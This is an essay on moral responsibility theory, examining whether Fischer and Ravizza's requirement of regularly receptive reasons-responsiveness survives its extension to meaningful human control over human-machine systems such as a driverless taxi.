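# Regular receptivity to reasons in systems of sensors, models and people

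## Guidance control and its extension to human-machine systems

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the control a person must have over an action to be morally responsible for it. A man who knocks over a lamp during an epileptic seizure causes it to fall, but he is not to blame, because the process that moved his arm could not have responded to a reason to keep still. Fischer and Ravizza, who published their full theory in 1998, base their account of responsibility on that kind of sensitivity to reasons.

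Their theory concerns one person's mind. Since 2018 a number of philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology, have extended it to systems in which sensors detect things, software classifies them and people make some of the judgments. They aim for meaningful human control, which is the kind of human control over an automated system that keeps people responsible for what it does. The extension keeps most of the original theory, but it seems to omit the requirement that the process behind an action recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense. It is not obvious that a system made of separate parts can meet this requirement.

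### The elements of guidance control

*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) states the definition in almost entirely technical terms: an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action "issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism".

A mechanism is the process that actually leads to the action. Suppose a woman drives past her usual motorway exit because she has remembered that her sister is ill and has decided to visit her. The mechanism is ordinary deliberation. To test this mechanism, Fischer and Ravizza vary the circumstances and keep the process the same. For example, would she have taken notice of a warning that the road ahead was flooded if she had been deliberating in the same way? How she would have behaved under a heavy sedative is irrelevant, because a different process would have led to her behaviour.

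None of this implies that she could have brought those other circumstances about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that the imagined scenarios only show that the actual mechanism has a certain disposition. The mechanism can have this disposition even if those scenarios never occur, just as salt in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never gets wet.

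Receptivity is the capacity to recognise that a fact counts for or against doing something. In Todd and Tognazzini's example, someone buys a concert ticket for $50. The mechanism that led to the purchase is receptive, at least in a weak sense, if the buyer, with the same kind of mechanism at work, would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy.

Reactivity is the further capacity to turn a recognised reason into a choice and then into behaviour. Phobias show that a person can recognise a reason but fail to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who does not go out into the street to help someone whom he could rescue without serious risk. He sees that he ought to help, but his fear makes it extremely difficult.

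Fischer and Ravizza require much more of receptivity than of reactivity. Receptivity must be regular, meaning that the reasons the agent would recognise across possible cases form an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons. Reactivity requires only one possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. They justify this weaker requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. Critics have attacked this claim, and Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer has since argued that the theory can do without it. The weaker requirement makes the case of the agoraphobic harder than it looks. If he would have left his flat because of a fire, his mechanism is weakly reactive, unless the fire would have triggered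 a different kind of mechanism.

That leaves the word "own". A brainwashed man may reason fluently from convictions that someone else planted in him, and his reasoning may respond to all sorts of considerations, yet there is a good case for not blaming him. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the agent has taken responsibility for the mechanism. She must see that her decisions have effects in the world and that other people may react to her morally because of those effects, and she must hold both views on appropriate evidence. The everyday case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give is a coin toss. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen a random procedure, and cannot blame the coin afterwards. (The toss is blind to reasons. The decision to rely on it need not be.)

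### From one mind to a system

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted assurance that humans, not algorithms, would remain responsible for decisions to kill. The principle attracted wide agreement, but policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply one. They argued that a person "in the loop" may still lack meaningful control, for instance if her only task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. She may also lack it if her actions make a real causal difference but she is in no position to appreciate what the machine can do.

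They started from Fischer and Ravizza because guidance control depends on what the process behind an action is sensitive to, and that process may have ordinary causes. They leave open whether it is the best theory of responsibility in general, but it avoids the problems of two other kinds of theory. Theories that tie responsibility to an exclusively human power to escape causation suggest that handing any decision to a machine destroys responsibility for it. Theories on which nobody is ever responsible for anything do not help designers either.

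Fischer and Ravizza have in mind mechanisms within a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control to human-machine systems by also counting devices as parts of the decision-making mechanisms through which people act. They cite work in cognitive science and philosophy on the "extended" mind in support. If devices do belong to the mechanism, the conditions for guidance control can apply to actions carried out through them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, draws the boundary wider still and includes in the system around a driverless car its operators, the surrounding traffic, and the legal and political arrangements under which it drives. But Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the mechanism fixed while the circumstances vary, and the more a mechanism contains, the harder it is to say what holding it fixed would mean.

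Reasons-responsiveness turns into a condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking. They take the idea from Robert Nozick, who proposed in 1981 that a person S knows a proposition P when four things are the case:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The last two are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were otherwise. The plain "if … then" of logic cannot capture this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate them with a television viewer who is watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is close to beating Nadal. He goes to get a coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, convinced that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won against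 Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he does not know that Federer won, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

Now put a device in the viewer's place. Suppose a soldier relies on some method M to find out whether there are children at a target. M tracks that fact if M would indicate children were they there, and would not indicate children were they absent. A system under meaningful human control has to do this twice over. It must track the relevant facts, and it must track the relevant moral reasons of the people who deploy it, so that its behaviour would change if either of these changed. The condition in full is that the system must respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many levels of models, software and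 devices separate a human being from the eventual effects. (The humans in question need not be the operators; designers or legislators may do.)

Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies very well. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

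Ownership, for its part, becomes tracing. The familiar idea behind the word is that responsibility can run back to an earlier moment: a driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for the crash, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. In a system the line may also run back to other people. The tracing condition is that the system's actions or states should be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand,

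- (a) the capabilities of the system and the possible effects of its use in the world, and
- (b) that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward her because of how the system affects the world and because of the role she occupies.

The same person has to satisfy both clauses of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met in this case, even though the two groups together have all the understanding it requires.

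### A taxi and a school bus

A worked case makes all this easier to handle. The one that follows is invented throughout, including the division of labour.

A driverless taxi is taking a passenger along a two-lane road. Ahead, a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, and the local law requires traffic in both directions to stop. Children may be about to cross, which would be a sufficient reason to stop even without the law.

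The taxi relies on several components to recognize this reason. Its sensors detect flashing red lights. A model classifies the vehicle carrying them as a school bus, tow truck, delivery van or other type. When the model's confidence falls below a set level, the taxi sends an image and a question to a remote worker, who answers whether the vehicle is a school bus. The planning software applies the brakes once the sensors have detected flashing lights and either the model or the worker has identified the vehicle as a school bus.

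In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the sensors, the model and the worker together provide receptivity, while the planning software and the brakes provide reactivity. Only the worker can understand why a stopped school bus matters, and she sees only the cases that the model classifies with low confidence. If the model classifies a school bus as a delivery van with high confidence, she is not asked about it, and her good judgment makes no difference.

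Tracing can fail here much as it did with the weapon. An engineer at the taxi company might know that low sun washes out the flashing lights, but believe that the remote staff are responsible for mistakes on the road. The remote staff might accept that responsibility, but believe that the taxi consults them about every bus. Then nobody both knows about the problem and feels responsible for it.

### Range without pattern

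Whether the taxi satisfies the tracking condition depends on how well it must respond to reasons, and the restatement differs from the original on this point. In summarising Fischer and Ravizza, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that the agent's mechanism must allow him to recognise strong reasons and act on them "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". This changes both parts of the theory. Fischer and Ravizza required reactivity in only one possible scenario, so a broad range is a much stronger requirement. For receptivity, they required the agent's recognitions of reasons to form an understandable pattern, which a broad range does not guarantee. The main text of the 2018 paper and the footnotes to its two conditions omit the pattern requirement. They contain no argument against it either, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven most likely lost it in condensing a long theory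 into a few paragraphs.

Comparing two versions of the taxi makes the loss clear. Suppose each makes a hundred varied approaches to a stopped school bus and recognises the reason to stop in ninety-five of them. The fog-blind taxi's five failures all occur in dense fog. The erratic taxi's five failures have nothing in common that anyone studying them can find. It recognises the bus when two children are standing at the kerb but misses it when there are twelve, and recognises it in drizzle at dusk but misses it on a clear morning. The two taxis are equal on any measure that counts cases, but a company could keep the fog-blind taxi off the road in fog, while it would not know when to withdraw the erratic one.

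Read strictly, Nozick's conditionals require a system to recognise a stopped school bus whenever there is one, at least in circumstances close to the actual ones, so there are no misses to worry about. Sensors and models are not this reliable, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim that they are. They allow probabilistic systems to count as tracking, and suggest that in practice people may need to set a "reasonable threshold" of reliability for a particular purpose. Such a threshold limits the number of misses but not the circumstances in which they occur.

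Some of their design advice is similar. They suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may arguably stay under meaningful human control if separate lanes keep it away from them. By the same logic, the company could route the erratic taxi around schools at the beginning and end of the day. The taxi would then meet fewer buses and so miss fewer, but it would respond as erratically as before to those it did meet. One could reply with some force that the routing is now part of the system, but this reply is weaker on days when roadworks disrupt the route.

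Later restatements of tracking also omit the pattern. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe the condition as acting through a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons, "especially strong ones". Kozlovski breaks it into steps for a driverless car, which must identify all the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and determine what to do. Kozlovski also contrasts decisions based on relevant reasons with "random or arbitrary processes". This contrast is closer to Fischer and Ravizza's view. It excludes a taxi that in effect flips a coin, but it does not clearly exclude the erratic taxi, which stops for the right reason whenever it recognises one and errs only in which reasons it recognises.

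Of these writers, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, come closest to restoring the demand. One property they recommend to engineers is that a system's humans and AI agents have "mutually compatible representations". In the taxi, this would mean roughly that the model and the remote worker sort vehicles in compatible ways. That would probably help, but the components could agree in every case and still get some cases right and others wrong with no regular pattern.

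Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also discuss a thermometer, whose mercury tracks temperature by rising and falling with it. If the mercury moved at random, they point out, nobody could properly understand the thermometer, and they treat this as a failure of tracing. An erratic pattern would therefore matter for tracing, because it could leave nobody able to understand the system's capabilities. But they consider only the extreme case of randomness and do not say how a system's recognitions must fit together when they are less than random. The erratic taxi gets ninety-five cases in a hundred right, which is far from random, yet its failures make no sense to anyone.

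Fischer and Ravizza designed their requirement for one person, who sees the lights, recognises a school bus and thinks of the children. In the taxi, those tasks are divided among a sensor, a model and a remote worker at a screen. Can a system divided in this way recognise reasons in an understandable pattern?

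## What regular receptivity requires

Fischer and Ravizza arrived at the pattern requirement by correcting an earlier version of their theory, called weak reasons-responsiveness. In that version, an agent had enough control over an action if, in at least one possible scenario, the same mechanism would have led her to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and to act on it. A sufficient reason is one strong enough, all things considered, to justify acting differently. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza 1998), a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, argues that this condition is too weak. It also rejects strong reasons-responsiveness, on which the agent would do otherwise whenever she had sufficient reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the main objection to the strong version, which is that people who knowingly do wrong would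 fail it and so would not count as acting freely.

Their replacement lies between the two, and regular receptivity is the more demanding part of it. Todd and Tognazzini set out the definition from the 1998 book in two clauses. Receptivity is regular exactly when both of them hold:

1. In some possible scenarios, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it, with the same kind of mechanism at work.
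2. These scenarios form "an understandable pattern of reasons-recognition".

Taken literally, the second clause covers only the scenarios in which the agent succeeds. Todd and Tognazzini explain it more broadly, as requiring that the scenarios in which she would recognise a sufficient reason and those in which she would not together make an understandable pattern. The broader reading must be right, because nobody could find a gap by looking only at successes.

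### Why one recognised reason is not enough

The buyer of the $50 concert ticket satisfies the first clause, since she would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. But Todd and Tognazzini suppose that she would not have recognised a price of $6 million as a sufficient reason. If she would have been deliberating as usual in both cases, it is hard to see how she could understand that $5 million is too much for a concert but not that $6 million is. They conclude that she is not morally responsible for buying the ticket unless she has some explanation that makes sense of the difference.

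She paid $50 and never faced either of the other prices, but they matter because they show what she can take into account when she deliberates. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) describes a man called Eric who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy Super Bowl tickets, but would not see $1,001, $1,002, $2,000 or $5,000 as one. Eric doesn't seem to understand why $1,000 was a reason. He responds to that one figure, much as the classifier trained on wolves and huskies responded to snow.

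An agent does not become regularly receptive to reasons just by recognising more of them. The philosopher Michael McKenna, in *Reasons reactivity and incompatibilist intuitions* (2005), discusses Edwina, who could help Edward, a man with no toes. The only reason she would recognise for helping him is that he is wearing a Yankees baseball cap. Suppose she would also see a reason to help Edward if he had just been singing a Beatles song, or if he smelled of garlic. She would then recognise three reasons, but the pattern would be as perverse as before. McKenna credits the point to Fischer and Ravizza.

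Edwina and the ticket buyer go wrong in different ways. The buyer responds to the price, which matters, but the prices at which she would recognise a reason do not fit with the prices at which she would miss one. Edwina's three reasons do not conflict with each other, but they have nothing to do with whether a man without toes needs help.

Fischer and Ravizza do not require such a pattern in reactivity, because they think that a single reaction shows a general capacity to react. The ticket buyer shows that nothing similar holds for recognising reasons. The lower standard for reactivity also lets them blame people who know better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she goes on waltzing after hearing that her mother is badly injured, while admitting that she ought to stop. She recognises the reason but does not react to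 it, and this need not excuse her. The weak point in their argument is the claim that one reaction shows a general capacity. They discuss Brown, who is addicted to the drug Plezu and would resist it only if a strong reason gave him considerably more energy or focus. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a different mechanism would then be operating. But one could just as well hold that Brown has a single mechanism that can react only to strong reasons, in which case one reaction would not establish a capacity to react to weaker ones. To address this, McKenna requires somewhat more reactivity, though still less than receptivity.

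### Order among reasons

It is possible to state exactly what is wrong with the ticket buyer's pattern. The definition that follows is not Fischer and Ravizza's, and it captures only part of what they want. Take all the reasons of one kind, such as prices that count against buying a ticket, and rank them by strength. Hold the mechanism fixed, and let *R* be the set of those reasons that the agent would recognise. Her pattern is order-respecting if, for any two reasons *r* and *s* of that kind:

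if *r* is in *R*, and *s* is stronger than *r*, then *s* is in *R*.

Where the reasons lie on a single scale, as prices do, this amounts to a threshold. The agent may miss reasons below some point, but she recognises every reason above it. The ticket buyer's *R* contains $5 million but not $6 million, so her pattern does not respect order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which Matilda needs money and would stop waltzing for $1,000, but not for $1,001 or any other sum. She would respect order if she would stop for $1,000 or any larger sum, even if she would not stop for $100.

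"Stronger" has to mean stronger for this person in these circumstances. A price of $60,000 is a stronger objection for a nurse than $6 million is for some billionaires, so comparing them wouldn't show whether either person's pattern is orderly.

A pattern can be understandable without following the order. Suppose the ticket buyer wrongly believes that the orchestra is running a publicity stunt in which it refunds any payment above $5.5 million. She would object to a price of $5 million but not to one of $6 million. This breaks the order, but she has the kind of story that Todd and Tognazzini ask for.

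An order-respecting pattern also need not be understandable. The definition puts no limit on where the threshold falls, so a nurse who would object to a ticket price only once it reached $40 million satisfies it. An agent who recognises no reasons satisfies it too, because it concerns only what must follow once she recognises one. (Fischer and Ravizza's first clause excludes her.) Even Edwina satisfies it, because the cap, the song and the garlic are not weaker and stronger versions of the same thing, so they have no order for her to break.

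Many good reasons also can't be ranked. A woman has promised to spend the evening with a friend, and the same evening is her last chance to hear a great pianist. Both facts bear on what she should do, and perhaps neither is the stronger reason. If she sees one and overlooks the other, the order condition doesn't apply to her, although an observer might still find her oversight very odd.

### The outside observer and contact with reality

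To deal with cases like Edwina's, Fischer and Ravizza require the pattern to be understandable to "a third party who understands the agent's values and beliefs", according to a summary of their view that Coates and Swenson quote. Todd and Tognazzini say that Fischer and Ravizza think of this test as a hypothetical interview after the event. The agent has to be disposed, in an appropriate sense, to tell a story that would make her pattern understandable, but she doesn't actually have to explain herself to anyone. McKenna describes the interviewer as an idealised figure who is sane and reasonable.

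The interviewer needs to know the agent's values and beliefs because a sensible pattern of choices can seem incoherent without them. Suppose a man would refuse a ticket at $1,300 but accept one at $1,400. The interviewer is baffled until she learns that he thinks the number thirteen is unlucky. She can then work out that he would also refuse at $13 and $130, even if she does not share his superstition.

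She has to be sane and reasonable because otherwise the test would accept anything that an agent found natural. McKenna says the test should ensure that the pattern is not bizarre and that it meets an objective criterion, which will show that the agent is "in tune" with reality. This demand is minimal. The superstitious man is wrong about thirteen, but he still recognizes prices, dates and other people's needs much as everyone else does. Edwina, by contrast, has lost contact with the facts that make help appropriate.

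The interviewer can reach one verdict by considering the agent's beliefs and the opposite verdict by insisting on contact with reality. Suppose a woman believes that mobile-phone masts read her thoughts, and that each additional mast reads them more clearly. She takes a long way home to avoid a street with one mast, and would turn down a good job to avoid an office near three. Away from the masts, she recognises reasons as well as anyone. If her brother sprained his ankle in the park, she would see that she ought to go and help him. If he were beside one mast, she would see sufficient reason to go to him for a heart attack but not for a sprain. If he were beside three, she would not see sufficient reason even for a heart attack.

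An interviewer who knew this woman's beliefs could predict all of these judgments. The pattern is also order-respecting, since at any given distance from the masts she never recognises a minor emergency while missing a graver one of the same kind. But what she recognises depends on the masts, which have no more bearing on her brother's need for help than a baseball cap has on Edward's. The pattern is understandable only if the interviewer goes by the woman's beliefs rather than the facts.

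Read carefully, the first clause removes part of the difficulty, because it counts only scenarios in which there really is sufficient reason to do otherwise. Masts do not read thoughts, so the woman recognizes no real reason when she makes her detours, and no number of detours would make her more receptive. Her failures beside the masts do count against her receptivity, because there she misses reasons that really exist.

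How the interviewer should judge those failures depends on how she treats the woman's beliefs. If she accepts them and asks only whether the pattern follows, any sufficiently systematic delusion will pass, and the demand for contact with reality will rule nothing out. If she insists that the beliefs be true, she will fail people who make ordinary mistakes, such as a traveller who sees no reason to hurry because he has misread the timetable. It seems best for her to use the beliefs to find the pattern, and then judge, as a sane person, whether they are enough in contact with reality.

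The traveller passes this version of the test, because he would start running if someone showed him the right page. Whether the woman passes depends on how she would respond to evidence that masts cannot read thoughts. If no evidence could change her mind, there is a good case that she is out of touch with reality about masts. But we cannot assume that delusions in general are like this, since philosophers disagree about whether people with delusions can respond to evidence against them.

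It would also be a mistake to infer from the delusion that she is not responsible for anything. *Delusions and responsibility for action* (2017), a post on the *Imperfect Cognitions* blog, warns against such inferences. Poor reality testing, the ability to check one's beliefs against the world, may also have affected the decisions that led someone to commit a crime, but this hypothesis needs testing. Two people with schizophrenia can behave in almost entirely different ways.

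Fischer and Ravizza can respect this caution because they assess the mechanism behind a particular action. When the woman buys bread in a street without masts, she may be acting from a mechanism that passes. It is harder to settle whether this is the same mechanism that fails beside her brother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples and intuition here and have no principled way to tell mechanisms apart. Ishtiyaque Haji, who defends a similar theory, is more specific and holds fixed both the desire that leads directly to the action and the agent's scheme of values. On his approach, one could argue that the woman acts from different mechanisms in the two cases, because her fear of the masts helps to produce only one of the actions.

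### Moral reasons

A person could meet all of these demands and have no moral sense. A swindler, for example, might recognise risks, prices and legal penalties in a coherent order. He has his facts right and an interviewer could easily follow his thinking, but he never treats another person's pain as a reason for anything. Fischer and Ravizza exclude him by requiring that some of the reasons an agent recognises be moral. They do not extend this requirement to reactivity. As Todd and Tognazzini state the theory, the one reason on which the agent would act need not be moral.

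The requirement to recognise "some" moral reasons is easy to meet if we read "some" literally. A swindler would meet it even if the only moral reason he recognised was to keep his promises to his daughter. An interviewer might still fail him, because he could have trouble explaining why a promise matters only when he makes it to her.

A person may notice a morally important fact without recognising it as a moral reason. For example, a thief may see a shopkeeper's distress as a reason not to rob the shop, but only because it will bring the police. Coates and Swenson have a related contrast in mind when they write that children and young teenagers are less capable of appreciating the significance of moral reasons "as such", and are therefore less principled in applying them. If so, a weak grasp of why a moral reason matters will tend to show in the pattern, just as Eric's weak grasp of prices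 does.

### Regularity and a good record

One person can respond to reasons more regularly than another while being right less often. Suppose that two students can each afford at most $50 for a concert, so each has sufficient reason to refuse a ticket at any of ten prices, from $100 to $1,000 in steps of $100. Ana would recognise this at $500 and above, and Ben at every price except $700. Ben gets nine of the ten cases right and Ana only six, but Ana's pattern is more regular. An interviewer could make sense of her threshold on learning that she thinks carefully about money only when a month's rent is at stake, whereas nobody can say what is special about $700. The fog-blind taxi and the erratic taxi also had different patterns, but they were equally accurate.

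Regular receptivity concerns what a person would recognise, so it also doesn't depend on how often the awkward case comes up. If no concert hall ever charges $700, Ben may never make a mistake about ticket prices, but he would still miss the reason if he met it. Similarly, a person who buys only one ticket in her life can be regularly receptive when she buys it.

Fischer and Ravizza also don't expect perfect consistency. They write that regularity "need not be absolute", in a remark that Todd and Tognazzini quote. They point out that everyone makes some mistakes and that how much regularity to require is a matter of judgment. Ana might let a price of $520 pass one evening when she is tired and balk at $480 the next morning. This strictly breaks the order, but it would not puzzle an interviewer for long. A more tolerant order condition would require only that a person be at least as likely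 to recognise a stronger reason as a weaker one of the same kind. Ben fails even this condition, because he is sure to recognise the reason at $600 and sure to miss it at $700.

The more irregularity the theory tolerates, the harder it is to say when gaps in receptivity are too many or too strange. Todd and Tognazzini's main objection to the theory relies on this difficulty. They describe a man who recognises people's pain as a reason not to slap them, except in the case of one person.

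### Range and intelligibility

Coates and Swenson hold that an agent's regular receptivity comes in degrees and that responsibility varies with it. According to them, Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold that a person either meets or does not, and allow only blameworthiness to come in degrees.

Coates and Swenson describe two ways in which receptivity can vary. An agent may be sensitive to a wider or narrower range of reasons. Tara knows a great deal about wine and considers tannins and terroir when she chooses a bottle, so she is receptive to reasons about wine that most people miss. Jared grew up in a home that put little emphasis on manners, and he is not very sensitive to reasons of etiquette, although he is regularly receptive in general.

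An agent may also process reasons more or less intelligibly. Larry has little money to spare and regards Super Bowl tickets as too expensive when they cost more than $1,000. That is understandable, but it would be less so if he did not also object to tickets costing more than $500. He would not be obviously irrational, unlike someone who objected to paying $1,000 but not $1,001, but an observer who knew his finances would find a $500 limit easier to understand. With either limit, Larry would reject every higher price, so the difference in intelligibility must come from how well each limit fits the rest of his life.

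Range and intelligibility can vary separately. Jared has a narrow range for etiquette, but anyone who knows how he grew up can understand the gap. A wine expert might notice every relevant feature of a bottle but weigh them in a way nobody else could follow. The distinction is less clear in Larry's case, because he recognises more reasons if he objects to everything above $500 than if he objects only above $1,000. The distinction works best if range refers to the kinds of reasons an agent can recognise, and intelligibility to how she sorts the cases. Only genuine reasons can widen the range; otherwise Edwina could become more receptive by learning to respond to garlic.

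Coates and Swenson use both dimensions to explain why people usually blame adolescents less than adults. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Either would have held back if they had noticed a security camera, so Coates and Swenson take the two to be equally reactive. But Alexandra is probably sensitive to fewer of the relevant reasons than Davis, and worse at processing them intelligibly. She passes the threshold for responsibility but deserves less blame than he does. Coates and Swenson rely on a general appeal to life experience for their claim about teenagers, and they acknowledge that poor impulse control, a failure of reactivity, may account for some of the difference.

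## What counts as recognising a reason when several components share the work

In the definition of regular receptivity, the mechanism is receptive, but the agent recognises the reasons. Todd and Tognazzini write that "the agent recognizes the sufficient reason to do otherwise". This makes no difference for the ticket buyer, since the mechanism is her own deliberation. The driverless taxi's mechanism consists of its sensors, its model, the remote worker and the planning software, but it is not clear who the agent is. The passenger may be asleep, the worker sees only a few cases, and the engineers who built the taxi see none of them as they happen. Philosophers also disagree about whether a company can recognise anything.

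### Detecting, classifying and appreciating

Recognising a reason requires detecting a fact, classifying it, and appreciating that a fact of that kind counts for or against doing something. A human driver does all this so quickly that she rarely notices the separate steps. The steps also affect each other, since a driver who worries about children will look harder for them. In the taxi, the steps are divided among different components.

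| Step | A human driver | The taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | She sees red lights flashing. | The sensors register flashing red lights. |
| Classifying | She takes the vehicle for a school bus. | The model labels the vehicle, or the worker does if the model's confidence is low. |
| Appreciating | She understands that children may cross, so she ought to stop. | Engineers and lawmakers understood this when they wrote the rule that the planning software now applies. |

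The remote worker knows why school buses matter, but her task doesn't require her to appreciate that reason. She only has to answer whether the vehicle is a school bus, and someone who had never thought about road safety could answer just as well. The people who appreciated the reason did so in advance, perhaps years earlier, and about stopped school buses in general, so nobody needs to appreciate anything about the bus now in front of the taxi.

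One could object that only appreciation bears on receptivity. The ticket buyer knows the price but weighs it oddly. Todd and Tognazzini also mention a separate epistemic condition on responsibility, which concerns what the agent knows. A driver who fails to see a school bus because the sun is in her eyes doesn't know it is there, but she is not insensitive to children. By the same standard, the erratic taxi would have no problem with receptivity, since its rule about school buses is good and its only fault is that the fact that a bus is present often fails to reach that rule.

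This objection holds for the driver but not for the taxi. If we count devices as parts of the mechanism, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do, a classifier's mistake is a failure of the mechanism, whereas the sun in the driver's eyes is part of her circumstances. The formal definition also requires the agent to recognise the reason itself, which she cannot do without becoming aware of the fact. So all three steps count, though we learn different things from a failure at each. We would put much more blame on a driver who saw the bus and ignored it than on one who mistook it for a tow truck, even though a bystander would see only that the car did not stop in either case.

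### Divided receptivity in one person

Ramirez (2015), in *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, argues from psychopathy that the systems behind even one person's receptivity to reasons split into at least two subsystems. In *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, he says psychologists currently understand psychopathy as a disorder of the emotions that leads to repeated criminal and antisocial behaviour. He cites "successful" psychopaths as evidence that the disorder need not lead to crime.

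Some philosophers hold that psychopaths are not to blame for what they do, because they lack the emotions that make other people sensitive to moral reasons. Psychopaths are often impulsive, but *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, a post on the *Brains* blog, notes that philosophers and lawyers have worried mainly about their receptivity, that is, whether they really grasp moral reasons.

A man who quickly sees what serves his own interests but misses what he owes other people may not have a separate subsystem for each kind of reason. He might have one general capacity that is too weak to pick up moral reasons, just as a torch with a weak battery lights up near objects but leaves distant ones dark.

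If Ramirez is right, Fischer and Ravizza need to explain how the subsystems of receptivity form a single mechanism, because they base responsibility on one. Ramirez adds that they cannot rely on internalism about reasons for action, which is roughly the view that what a person has reason to do depends on her own motives, because they want their theory to be neutral about the nature of reasons. He argues that their earlier attempts to deal with psychopathy appeal to internalism anyway. He also thinks that reactivity divides into subsystems, so a capacity to act on one reason need not be a capacity to act on all of them.

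This slightly supports the claim that the taxi recognises reasons. If receptivity to reasons has parts even in ordinary, responsible people, then having parts cannot by itself prevent a system from recognising reasons. But people's responsibility is in doubt when one of those parts seems to be missing or disconnected. The parts have to work together, and it is unclear how they do so even in a person.

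A life can also lack unity over time. Imagine a man who devotes himself to his garden on Monday, has abandoned it for gambling by Wednesday, and cares about neither by Friday. Each decision, on its own, might come from a mechanism with a sensible pattern. Yet one can argue that he is less competent than someone whose projects fit together, and that moral sanity requires at least a minimal unity in one's plans. Fischer and Ravizza's test is not designed to detect this lack of unity, because it examines the mechanism behind one action. It assumes the agent's values are stable enough for an interviewer to learn.

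A company can be fragmented in the same way. One team might set the taxi to favour caution in March, and another might set it to favour speed in June after passengers complain of delays. Each setting could be orderly on its own, but the two teams would give different answers about what the company values.

### A person who appreciates what machines report

The most cautious way to fill the agent's place is to insist on a human being. The argument goes as follows:

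1. To recognise a reason, one must appreciate that a fact counts for or against an action.
2. Only people can appreciate this.
3. People can appreciate facts that they learn about through instruments.

A human-machine system recognises a reason only when a person in it appreciates that reason using information from its machines. When a ship's officer sees an echo on the radar at night and changes course to avoid a fishing boat, she recognises the reason to turn, and the radar only provides information. She does not have to understand radar. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2000) allows for this, since its conception of a mechanism does not require the agent to know everything about the mechanism's inner workings or where its inputs come from.

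This fits the officer well, but the taxi alerts nobody when its model's confidence is high. A defender of the argument could accept that no one recognises the reason in those cases, but that would be a large concession, because the company built the taxi so that people would rarely have to look.

Alternatively, the defender could look for a person who appreciated the reason earlier. A traveller who sets an alarm for an early train appreciates the reason for getting up the night before, and the alarm does not need to appreciate it in the morning. Perhaps the engineers likewise appreciate the reasons for the taxi's behaviour in advance, so the taxi does not need to appreciate them on the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to be among the people whose reasons a system must track, so this idea suits their theory.

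But a general rule captures only part of what the engineers who wrote it understood. Suppose that a stopped school bus is on fire, the children are safely away from the road, and a teacher is waving cars on so that a fire engine can get through. Any of the engineers would see at once that the taxi ought to move, but their rule keeps it where it is. Their understanding explains why the rule is sensible. It does not extend the taxi's receptivity to cases that the rule leaves out, because the engineers are not part of the mechanism operating on the road.

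A system also does not recognise a reason merely because someone on duty appreciates it. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, considers a member of a company who notices that the company is damaging the environment but does nothing. She writes that the member has discovered the damage but the company has not. The taxi's remote worker could easily be in this position. She may be alarmed by an image of a child running out from behind a delivery van, but if she can only answer whether the van is a school bus, the correct answer is no, which conveys nothing about the child.

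### The organisation as the agent

Hess holds that corporations act from "their own reasons-responsive mechanisms" and are morally responsible when they do. If she is right, perhaps the taxi company is the agent that recognises the school bus, with the sensors as something like its eyes.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, set out the strategy behind this view. They describe beliefs, desires and the control of action by their functions, meaning what produces them and what they produce. They argue that rational agency requires only states with these functions, and that real corporations have structures that perform them.

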